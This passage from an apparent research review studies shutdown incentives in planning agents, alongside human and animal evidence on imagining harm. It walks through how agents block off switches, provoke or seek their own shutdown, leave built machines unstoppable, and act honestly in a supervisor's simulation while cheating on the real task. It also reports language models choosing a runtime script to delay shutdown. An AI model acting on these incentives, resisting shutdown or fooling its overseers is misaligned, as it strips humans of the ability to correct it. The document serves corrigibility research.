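In that environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and gets the same number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct rewards shrinks towards 0 as the sequence gets longer. Ordinary AIXI's probability stays above some fixed positive number. Joint AIXI's hypotheses have to generate the actions as well as the rewards, and no program can generate these action sequences.

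The failure happens only if someone picks actions to mislead the agent. Joint AIXI picks its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever pick a sequence that misleads it.

Wyeth and Hutter also give a partial remedy, rescaling joint AIXI's predictions so that the probabilities always add up to 1. The rescaled agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, even with misleading actions. Whether this also works in environments that involve chance is an open question. But rescaling also removes the missing probability that represents AIXI's death in Martin and colleagues' account. So unless its hypotheses include an explicit state for being off, the rescaled agent always expects another percept.

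Another solution is *reflective AIXI*, which gives the programs the agent considers access to an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves use the oracle, so the agent can be one of its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach to embeddedness, but its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective oracle to their own agents and also construct an alternative.

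### A shutdown button

Suppose a warehouse robot can either let an operator reach its shutdown button or block the way. It has learned that after someone presses the button, a robot outputs only a *null action*, which does nothing. Two of the planners that Meulemans and colleagues describe would use this knowledge differently.

The one-step planner chooses its next action and assumes it will then act as its self-model predicts. If it lets the operator reach the button, its rollout continues with null actions. The full planner uses only its environment model and looks for the best action at every future step. In its rollout, the robot keeps sorting parcels after the press, although its self-model assigns this almost no probability.

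The evidential rule makes this mistake worse. When the full planner simulates sorting a parcel after the press, it treats the sorting as evidence that the button is broken. It then plans as if the button were broken and expects to lose nothing if the operator presses it. The robot has only left the shutdown out of its plan, but it may look as if it accepts being shut down. A designer could correct this by making the environment model treat every action after the press as having no effect.

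For the one-step planner, let b be the probability that the button works. V_on is the return if the robot stays on, and V_null is the return if all its later actions are null. Letting the operator press the button is worth bV_null + (1 − b)V_on, while blocking it, if that costs nothing, is worth V_on. The difference is

b(V_null − V_on)

The self-model supplies b, which is never negative. Whether the robot prefers to block the operator therefore depends on V_null − V_on, that is, on how a world in which the robot does nothing scores under its current goal.

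Suppose the goal gives 1 for every parcel that anyone sorts, and the robot sorts one parcel per step. Let γ be 0.9, so V_on is 10, and let b be 0.99.

| What happens after the press | V_null | Change in value from allowing the press |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sorts parcels | 0 | −9.9 |
| Another robot sorts one parcel per step | 10 | 0 |
| A faster robot sorts 1.2 parcels per step | 12 | +1.98 |

The robot predicts the same null actions in each case. If it thought the button worked only half the time, the loss in the first row would shrink to 5. If the goal counted only parcels that this robot sorts, a replacement would make no difference, and V_null would be 0 in every row.

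The table also assumes that the goal still counts after the robot stops observing. If the robot instead maximises the rewards it receives, V_null is 0 by default, and the sign of V_on determines whether shutdown is bad, neutral or good, as with any other ending. Hibbard proposes utility functions that score the state of the world, as represented in the agent's learned model, instead of the agent's observations. A robot with such a function could value parcels sorted after it has been switched off, even though it will never see them. Designers can also try to make V_null equal to V_on, so that the button is neutral whatever happens to the parcels.

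## What people and animals show about imagining one's own harm

People can imagine being hurt, and most try to avoid it. Psychologists call picturing a particular future event, such as a visit to the dentist, *episodic simulation*. It is the closest human counterpart to a planning agent's rollout. If episodic simulation alone produced aversion, two people who pictured the same injury equally well should avoid it equally.

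### Rats that turn back

Episodic simulation seems to draw on the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain that people need in order to remember events. In 2007, Hassabis and colleagues asked five patients with hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach, and most of them could describe only fragments. Squire and colleagues reported in 2010 that patients whose damage was confined to the hippocampus could imagine future events normally, so researchers still disagree about how essential the hippocampus is.

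Researchers can directly record something like a rollout in rats. Many hippocampal neurons are *place cells*, which fire when the animal is at a certain spot. When a rat pauses in a maze, these cells sometimes fire in the order of the spots along a path. *The Interplay of Hippocampus and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Memory-Based Decision Making* describes this *replay* as running either backwards, which may help the animal learn, or forwards, which may help it recall and plan routes.

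Wu and colleagues (2017) let rats explore a straight track and then gave them two mild shocks at one end. Afterwards the rats walked towards that end, stopped and turned around. According to the review *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, the replay just before they turned reliably followed the path into the shock zone, so the rats apparently simulated entering the zone before they turned back.

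In other experiments, rats replay a path and then follow it. The review concludes that replay influences an animal's behaviour but does not determine it. It also suggests that the hippocampus may work with the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and that the amygdala would supply the good or bad value of the replayed experience. A planning program likewise separates predicting an outcome from valuing it.

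But a replay that comes before a turn need not cause it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* offers a simpler explanation, that replay enters the shock zone because the animal has been there before. Wu and colleagues' rats at first preferred the dark half of the track, where the shocks later came. The model's simulated agent ran 30 laps on a track of 20 positions, received one shock, and then generated 20 replays of ten steps each. In this account, replay helps the agent learn to avoid the place, much as imagined rollouts train the policy of a Dreamer agent. To find out whether a rat needs the replay at the moment it turns, experimenters would have to interrupt the replay.

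### Taking the stronger shock

People often want to get a punishment over with, though an agent that discounts the future should prefer it later. In *Neurobiological substrates of dread* (2006), Berns and colleagues scanned people's brains while they waited for an electric shock to the skin. Some disliked waiting so much that they chose a higher voltage to avoid it. Activity in the rear parts of the brain's pain network rose at a different rate in these "extreme dreaders" than in mild ones, even when they had no choice to make.

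*Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2013) measured people's preference for having pain sooner rather than later. Its 35 participants chose between different numbers of shocks to the hand at different times, up to about 15 minutes ahead, and received what they chose. The later option had more shocks as often as it had fewer, so somebody who didn't care about timing would have picked it half the time. On average, participants picked it 29% of the time.

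Participants varied widely around the average. Story and colleagues excluded two who did not mind the shocks. Eight others always took the sooner shocks, however many there were. Of the remaining 25, twelve preferred sooner shocks, seven showed no preference about timing, four preferred later ones, and two changed direction as the delay grew. All of them had the same information about how many shocks would come and when, but they valued it differently.

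In the model that fitted best, a person pays a small cost of dread at every moment of waiting, and the cost grows as the pain approaches. A simple version for a pain of size x that is T minutes away is:

cost = γᵀx + α(γx + γ²x + … + γᵀx)

The first term is the discounted pain. The bracket is the total dread, weighted by α. Let x = 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.2.

| Delay | Discounted pain | Dread | Total cost |
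|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 5.9 | 7.4 | 13.3 |
| 20 minutes | 1.2 | 15.8 | 17.0 |

This person would accept a pain of 13 now to avoid a pain of 10 in five minutes. If α were 0, the same person would delay the pain as long as possible.

Dread is probably the best human evidence for the strong hypothesis, because anticipating harm seems to be unpleasant in itself. But dread led people to choose more harm. It also depended on more than the prediction, since participants chose the sooner shocks less often when Story and colleagues described the same shocks as a reduction from a higher number. A standard planning agent has no counterpart to dread, because it subtracts the predicted harm once and adds no further penalty for having predicted it.

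Choosing sooner pain also doesn't show what a person feels while waiting. *Social discounting of pain* uses "dread" only as a label for that choice, so the term, like "anticipatory aversion," implies nothing about feelings.

### Plans that stop at a loss

In the examples so far, the value came after the prediction was complete. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) reports that people stopped a prediction partway through when they reached a bad outcome.

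The study's 46 volunteers had to plan sequences of two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes. Each move won or lost a fixed amount: a gain of 140 or 20, a loss of 20, or a large loss. The large loss was 140 for one group, 100 for the second and 70 for the third, and a gain of 140 could follow it.

In the group with losses of 140, a planner could ignore every path through a large loss without earning less, because an equally good path always avoided it. In the group with losses of 70, ignoring those paths reduced earnings. For example, losing 70 and then winning 140 leaves a profit of 70, but a planner who stops at the loss sees only −70.

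Huys and colleagues fitted a model with two probabilities that a person would stop thinking further ahead along a sequence of moves, one for after a large loss and one for after any other move. The estimate for large losses was higher for 14 of 15 people in the group with losses of 70, 12 of 16 in the group with losses of 100, and 14 of 15 in the group with losses of 140. People pruned sequences after large losses about as much when it cost them money as when it didn't, which suggests a reflex. They accepted a large loss at the start of a short sequence but tended to avoid the same loss deep in a long one. They also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this did not account for the pruning.

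A planner with this reflex would be slow to learn that a harm had stopped mattering. If the robot at the gap ended every rollout at a fall, it would never simulate the technician who carries it to the goal, so it would keep avoiding falls even if its world model were perfect. Huys and colleagues studied losses of money, however, so it is uncertain how far their result applies to bodily harm.

Pruning after large losses has replicated better than its link to depression. In the original experiment, healthy people with more symptoms of depression pruned more. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* found the same pruning after large losses, but no difference between depressed and healthy people.

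### Expecting oneself to fail

Anxious people often avoid things that are several steps away from any danger. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, point out that this is odd for a planner, who has no need to avoid a danger now if they can avoid it later. For example, a pedestrian who will wait for the signal before crossing is hardly safer from cars by staying at home.

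They propose that anxious people don't trust their own later choices. The value of action a in state s becomes:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [w max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) min Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. An ordinary planner assumes it will then take the best action, which is the case w = 1. A pessimist also gives some weight to the worst action. In the model this pessimism is mistaken, because the agent takes the action it values most at each step.

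Suppose a trip to the shop is worth 10, staying at home 0, and being hit by a car −100, with no discounting. At each crossing, a person can wait for the signal or step into the traffic.

- With w = 1, going out is worth 10, however many crossings there are.
- With w = 0.95 and one crossing, it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.
- With w = 0.95 and two crossings, reaching the second one is worth 4.5, so going out is worth 0.95 × 4.5 − 0.05 × 100, or about −0.7. The person stays at home.

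This person would have waited for the signal both times. The roads and the value of an accident are the same in all three cases, so the aversion to going out comes from a mistake in the self-model. Yoo and colleagues' agent correctly expected to freeze, so it was sensible to keep its distance, but this person gives up going to the shop needlessly.

This example fits the weak hypothesis rather than the strong one, because the −100 is still necessary to keep the person at home. If stepping into the traffic ended the trip with a value of 0, two crossings would reduce the value of going out only to about 9, and the person would go.

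Zorowitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Fung and colleagues (2019) that fits the model well. Participants chose when to flee from a simulated predator. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, which left time for later decisions, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. If anxiety simply made being caught seem worse, one might expect them to flee earlier from both.

The model also gives an alternative explanation of pruning. Suppose that after losing 70, a person can either gain 140 or lose 20. With w = 0.5, the next step is worth 0.5 × 140 − 0.5 × 20 = 60, so the whole path is worth −10, and the person avoids it even though they considered the gain. If the gain were 240, the path would be worth 40, and the person should take it. A person who stops thinking at the loss would value the path at −70 in both cases. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest this kind of test, changing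 only what follows the loss.

### Planning for the worst tenth

A person could also predict everything correctly, including their own choices, and still care mostly about the worst results. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, describe this with *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. The parameter α is the fraction of outcomes included, starting from the worst. At α = 0.1, CVaR is the average of the worst tenth, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary average.

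The data came from 792 people who had each played 200 rounds of a game. In each round, a player made one choice, which usually but not always led to the expected second choice, and then either won a reward or didn't. For 40% of the players, a model with CVaR fitted better than one with ordinary averages, and many of these players had an α below 0.2. Under earlier models, their behaviour would have looked like slow learning or a habit of repeating choices. The worst outcome in this game was winning nothing, so the result is evidence about caution in general rather than about fear of harm.

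A planner that uses CVaR can mispredict its own later choices. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a move leads to a payoff of 2 with 90% probability and otherwise to a junction. Turning right at the junction pays 0. Turning left pays 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise. At the start, with α at 0.1, the agent considers only the worst tenth of outcomes, which is everything that happens at the junction. Turning left there averages 0.7 and turning right 0, so the agent plans to turn left. If it reaches the junction, it considers only the worst tenth of outcomes from that point. For turning left, that is now −2, so it turns right.

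One remedy is to judge every later choice from the starting point. Another is to apply CVaR again at each step to values that are already pessimistic. The second is consistent, but the caution compounds with each step. In one example, such an agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

*Peril, Prudence and Planning as Risk, Avoidance and Worry* (2022), by the same two researchers, extends this work to worry. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, explain that the 2022 paper combines CVaR with *prioritised replay*, a method for choosing what a planner simulates while it isn't acting. On this account, worry and rumination resemble planning that keeps returning to the worst cases. In a seminar with the same title as the 2022 paper, Dayan noted that researchers had not yet fully applied theories of risk, which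 come largely from finance and economics, to the study of such conditions.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a planner is cautious because it thinks harm is likely or because it gives more weight to bad outcomes. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* fitted a model to mice investigating an unfamiliar object, some boldly and some timidly. Either reason could explain the timid mice's behavior, and it was not possible to tell from the data which was correct.

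*Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety* found that people with anxiety disorders avoided risky gambles more than healthy people did but weighed losses against gains about the same. A possible reason is that they overestimate how likely the bad result is. The review *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes a similar bias in a perceptual task, where anxious and depressed people more often took an ambiguous stimulus to mean the worse of two outcomes. Both findings suggest that anxiety changes how likely people think a bad outcome is more than how bad they think it would be.

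### Knowing about a harm without minding it

Brain damage can sometimes separate knowledge of a harm from the reaction to it. Patients with *pain asymbolia*, which usually follows damage to the insula, a fold inside the cortex, say that a pinprick hurts but don't pull away, and some smile. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda described six such patients in 1988. The patients also reacted little or not at all to threatening gestures, which is more relevant here because a raised fist signals harm that hasn't happened yet. But a patient who ignores a fist may have failed to predict the blow, and philosophers dispute whether what these patients feel is really pain.

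The best-known evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose a net $250 over every ten cards after penalties. The other two pay $50 a card and gain a net $250 over every ten. In 1997, Bechara and colleagues compared healthy players with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a losing deck, and they switched to the winning decks, apparently before they could say why. The patients did not sweat in advance, and some kept choosing the losing decks even after working out which ones they were.

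Two studies give reason to doubt that this shows prediction without aversion. Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more thoroughly and found that those who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain their choice, so the sweating need not be a hunch that guides people before they know anything. Their result doesn't explain why some patients knew and still chose badly, but the order of the cards may. The bad decks start with large wins and no penalties, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy players.

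A smaller experiment more clearly separates knowing about a harm from reacting to it. In 1995, Bechara and colleagues showed people coloured slides and followed one colour with a blast from a loud horn. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides could say afterwards which colour came with the horn but did not sweat when it appeared. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides sweated at the colour but couldn't say which one it was. These are single patients, and sweating is not the same as avoiding something, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing about a harm is enough to produce aversion to it.

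### When the harm is one's own death

People, too, have to predict their own death without having experienced it. Dor-Ziderman and colleagues (2019) tested whether the brain makes this prediction. They used the *mismatch response*, a change in brain activity when a picture breaks the pattern of the pictures before it. This response shows that the brain expected something else.

Participants saw their own face or a stranger's, together with words that were either about death or negative in other ways. According to *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, a later study with the same method, the brain's response to an unexpected picture appeared after about 250 to 300 milliseconds in three of the four combinations. It was undetectable when the person's own face came with words about death. The researchers interpret this as a built-in assumption that death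 happens to other people. In the later study, long-term users of ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink, showed the same sign of denial.

If this interpretation is right, the threat weakens the prediction, much as a large loss cuts a plan short in Huys and colleagues' experiment. But a disturbing combination of face and word could also draw attention away from the pattern. The method measures a response to faces and words within a third of a second, not whether people who show the effect take more risks or make fewer plans for their death.

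The results differ for slower, deliberate thought. *Brain Activation during Thoughts of One's Own Death* scanned older adults and found activity specific to thinking of their own death in a region that helps control movement. The researchers suggest that this activity reflects the inhibition of such thoughts. The brain's response didn't simply grow with fear of death. In one other region, activity was lower in people who feared death more, and in another it was highest in those with a moderate fear.

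### Values older than the simulation

All these people and animals disliked injury before anyone tested them. Mahajan and Seymour list several things an animal can inherit, including its reward system, its initial policies and its initial estimates of value. Many animals, for example, are wary of anything new, which the researchers describe as starting life with pessimistic values. Such an animal can avoid a strange object without simulating what the object might do to it.

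Inherited values also change with the body's needs, as in the homeostatic agents that eat when they are hungry. Mahajan and Seymour report work by Goldstein and colleagues in which hunger or thirst suppressed an animal's lasting pain from an injury, so that it gave the same injury less weight and could look for food or water.

Mahajan and Seymour also raise the possibility that a serious injury is bad mainly because it leads to states from which an animal can no longer obtain rewards, which would make animals more like Omohundro's chess robot. A fixed penalty for damage would then be a shortcut for a long calculation about the future. If so, pain began as instrumental avoidance, but it came from natural selection rather than planning, because over many generations animals that ignored their injuries left fewer offspring. An individual animal therefore doesn't need to simulate anything to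 find an injury bad.

Experiments on people provide limited evidence about machines, because everyone who imagines an injury already has a stake in avoiding it, while an engineer can build an agent that never had such a stake. Patients with brain damage come closest to that agent, but they lost part of a system that had made them value their bodies since birth.

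## What this means for building agents that accept shutdown

Designers usually want a robot that keeps clear of the stairs but lets its operator switch it off. However, if a planner's rollouts include the off switch and continuing has a higher value than stopping, the planner has the same reason to avoid the switch as the stairs.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. The agent should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any agents it builds should be corrigible too. Most of the research covers the narrower problem of a shutdown button. The agent should do its job until someone presses the button, then shut down, and it shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press.

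### A robot with ten steps left

Suppose the warehouse robot with the shutdown button has only ten steps left in its shift and, as before, can sort one parcel per step. After the first step, an operator will arrive who has a 50% chance of pressing the button. The robot can spend the first step either sorting a parcel or blocking the way to the button. Its goal is to sort as many parcels as possible, without discounting later ones.

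| First step | Parcels if stopped | Parcels if it runs on | Chance of being stopped | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 1 | 10 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Block | 0 | 9 | 0% | 9 |

The robot blocks the switch. It would sort instead if the chance of someone pressing the switch were below one in nine, so a robot that rarely expects to be stopped can look corrigible when it isn't.

Designers could subtract points for blocking shutdown, and here a penalty of more than 3.5 would be enough. Soares and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to block, because a penalized robot would still gain from not being stopped and so would have a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover, such as hiding the operator's keys.

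### Compensation for being switched off

One way to remove the robot's incentive to block the switch is to give it x points for being switched off, in addition to its points for parcels already sorted. Sorting first is then worth 5.5 + 0.5x. The robot leaves the switch alone only if x is between 7 and 11. Below 7, it still blocks the switch, and above 11, it spends the first step pressing the switch itself. If interfering with the switch took only a tenth of a step, x would have to be between 8.8 and 9.2.

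A fixed payment also fails when circumstances change. With x at 9, the robot leaves the switch alone. But if a rush order triples the value of the last nine parcels, sorting first is worth 19 and blocking is worth 27, so the robot blocks the switch.

*Utility indifference* adjusts the payment automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A capable AI could take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong looks for a way to make it indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent has a normal goal U_N and a shutdown goal U_S. If nobody presses the button, its score is U_N. If somebody does, its score is U_S + f(a), where a is the action it took before the press and

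f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term is the score the agent would expect without a press, and the second is the score it expects for shutting down.

For the warehouse robot, let U_S be the number of parcels already sorted, minus 100 if the robot carries on after the operator presses the switch. If the robot sorts first, f is 10 − 1 = 9, so it gets 10 whether or not the operator presses the switch. It would get only 9 by blocking the switch first, so it sorts. If the operator then presses the switch, the robot stops, because f no longer depends on what it does and carrying on would reduce U_S by 100. The rush order would raise f to 27.

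Soares and colleagues prove that until someone presses the button, such an agent acts exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes nobody will press it. This causes trouble when the agent builds other machines. Suppose the robot writes software for the forklifts, and making them obey the off switch would lose it a tenth of a parcel. Even if U_S subtracts 1,000 for forklifts that keep running after a press, f rises by 1,000 to offset the penalty. The robot therefore avoids that loss and leaves the forklifts without a working off switch.

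The agent can also gain by arranging for its shutdown button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it just waits for the toss. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected score without a press is then 10, and the agent receives that amount as compensation when the coin lands tails. It therefore builds the arm, because it gets 10 either way. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

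Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the button press counterfactually instead of conditionally might solve the problem with the arm. They consider the forklift problem harder because it follows from the compensation itself. Armstrong's own version avoids this problem, but it still makes agents act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

### Agents that prefer to end

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the sign of the reward to make a capable agent end itself. Suppose the warehouse robot's designers subtract 2 from the reward for every step the robot is on, and being off still earns 0. Sorting first is now worth −5.5, and blocking is worth −11. Pressing its own switch in the first step is worth −2, so the robot does that.

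Such an agent is meant to act as a tripwire. It would keep working while it was too limited to find a way to end itself, and once it became competent enough, it would end itself instead of making itself more intelligent. Designers would not have to specify a forbidden level of capability that the agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues warn that the agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a fairly safe way to end itself is a significant design problem.

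*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) objects that an agent that shuts down at once is fairly safe but not useful. Designers could make the agent work for its shutdown, for example by locking the switch until the robot has sorted ten parcels. But if sorting them all is worth −10, and throwing a parcel at the operator gets the robot switched off after one step and is worth −2, throwing the parcel scores higher. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent that values shutdown too highly might deliberately do harm to get people to press the button.

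In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. If the AI worked out how to escape human control, they write, it would shut itself down instead of harming people. Their argument is convincing for a robot that can unlock its own switch, but weaker for one that needs a person to do it, since that robot has a reason to influence the person. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, also discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off, because a self-preserving system may already be able to prevent its shutdown by the time anyone notices how capable it is.

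### Planners that ignore interruptions

Designers can also leave the goal alone and change what the agent predicts. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions may differ from the ones their policy chose. Pressing the off switch is an example if the robot then stands still whatever its policy chooses.

Q-learning, a widely used model-free method, values an action by adding its reward to the value of the best next action, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). It uses the best next action even if an operator will make the robot do something else, so it values sorting first at 10 and blocking at 9, however likely the operator is to press the switch, and leaves the switch alone. A related method, *empirical Sarsa*, uses the next action the robot carried out, so it values sorting first at 5.5 and blocks the switch.

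Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct if nobody ever intervened, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. For this to hold, an operator must sometimes let the robot continue. Orseau and Armstrong had proved a similar result for interruptions in 2016. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that they call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, it learns a policy that would be optimal if no more occurred. According to *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Orseau and Armstrong's method works only if one of its parameters changes slowly enough.

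*Enter the Matrix* also points out that an agent gets less reward if an interruption ends the trial. Q-learning ignores changes to its actions but takes terminal states into account. If the training data record a press as the end of the episode, no next action follows it, so sorting first is worth 5.5 and a Q-learning robot also learns to block the switch.

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. *Virtual Sarsa* assumes that the policy's chosen action will be carried out, and evolution strategies keep whichever policies get the most reward.

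| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm both accepted the supervisor's control over its actions and protected itself from the whisky's effect on them. An agent that ignores the supervisor's control also ignores the whisky's effect, while one that learns to protect itself from the whisky also resists the supervisor.

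In a third world, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy and aborts the agent's real task if it cheats in the simulation. The Q-learning agent cheated in both the simulation and the real task, and the supervisor caught it. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved honestly in the simulation and then cheated on the real task. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer the Q-learning agent, although it gets less reward, because its cheating shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

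### A robot that is unsure of its goal

In the warehouse example, the operator presses the switch half the time whatever the robot is doing, so a press tells the robot nothing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, assume instead that the robot is trying to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. Its incentive to let the person decide is

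Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the plan's value to the person, and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. A rational person lets it go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. If the person is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose each parcel is worth 1 if the warehouse robot has understood its instructions and −3 if it has not, because it is then sending parcels to the wrong addresses. The operator knows which is true but makes the wrong decision with probability e. The last two columns show how high e can be before the robot blocks the switch.

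| Robot's confidence that it has understood | Value of sorting first if e is 0 | Value of blocking | Highest e | Highest e if blocking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 5.4 | 31% | 25% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 8.6 | 13% | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 11% | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the result in the bottom right corner: a robot that is certain of its goal, and loses nothing by blocking its off switch, defers only to a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain of its goal. But deferring can be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, where the car should not offer the child an off switch.

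A press can also give the robot a reason to stop, even if it could ignore the press. If e is 10% and the robot is 90% confident that it has understood, a press raises the probability that it has misunderstood from 10% to 50%. Sorting the other nine parcels is then worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 27 = −9. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, similarly argues that when an agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, an urgent request to stop is evidence of danger, and that an agent that cares about people's preferences also has a reason to respect the request itself. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when asked.

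This argument depends on the agent caring about what people want and learning about it correctly. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would still resist if its programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't cover their mistake in choosing that goal.

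The robot's uncertainty also shrinks as it learns, which leaves the operator less margin for error. *The Veto Variable* notes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did themselves, that if the robot can learn what people want in some other way, it may prefer to disable its switch, find out, and only then decide what to do.

### Neutrality about when to stop

Elliott Thornley proposes changing how an agent compares lives of different lengths, in response to his own theorem, which Thorstad sets out. Under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and try to cause a press if it prefers what would happen with one. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Another is that its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one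 or is exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley's agents prefer one *trajectory*, or course of events, to another only if they are shut down at the same time in both. Otherwise they have no preference, and in practice they choose at random. Together with other conditions, this implies *neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives anything up just to change when it is likely to be shut down.

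A neutral warehouse robot compares its two options separately for each shutdown time. If it is stopped early, sorting first yields 1 parcel and blocking yields 0. If it runs on, sorting first yields 10 and blocking yields 9. Sorting first is better in both cases, so the robot does that. This example assumes the barrier could fail, because the rule requires both shutdown times to remain possible. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment.

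To train this behaviour, researchers have the agent face the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices. On attempt i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the agent's score, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, a is how many times it has chosen that length before, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one eight times and the short one twice. On the eleventh attempt, the best long trajectory earns a reward of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the best short one earns 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37. The agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, so it does best by choosing each with equal probability and then scoring as high as it can. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, prove that the best policies for this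 reward behave this way, and they test the reward on simple agents in a grid world.

Cullen and colleagues extended the experiments to deep reinforcement learning and language models. In unfamiliar grid worlds, agents trained with this reward varied how long they lived. They also collected 11% to 17% more of the coins available for the lifespan they chose than agents with an ordinary reward. The order of the answer options had partly caused the first results for language models, so in October 2026 the researchers replaced them with the results now in *Towards shutdownable agents*.

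The main experiment tests whether a model will accept lower scores to make a late shutdown more likely. In one prompt, the model has to summarise a legal case. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early, in which case its summary scores 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, in which case it scores 9. If the model spends time on a script that manages its runtime, the chance of an early shutdown falls to 25%, but the scores drop to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its expected score takes the action and a neutral one declines. The table shows how often each model took it. In the last two columns, the possible gain was at most 0.6 points.

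| Model | Ordinary training | Neutrality training | Ordinary, small gain | Neutrality, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Training reduced the rate in every model, although the training prompts had only offered a choice between fixed shutdown times. More randomness alone doesn't explain this, because it would pull the rates towards 50%, and two fell below that. The models still took the action at least 95% of the time when it improved the result for one shutdown time without making the other worse. But a neutral model would never take it at a loss, and these models still did so in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test. They also chose only between described options, and none had to leave a real off switch alone.

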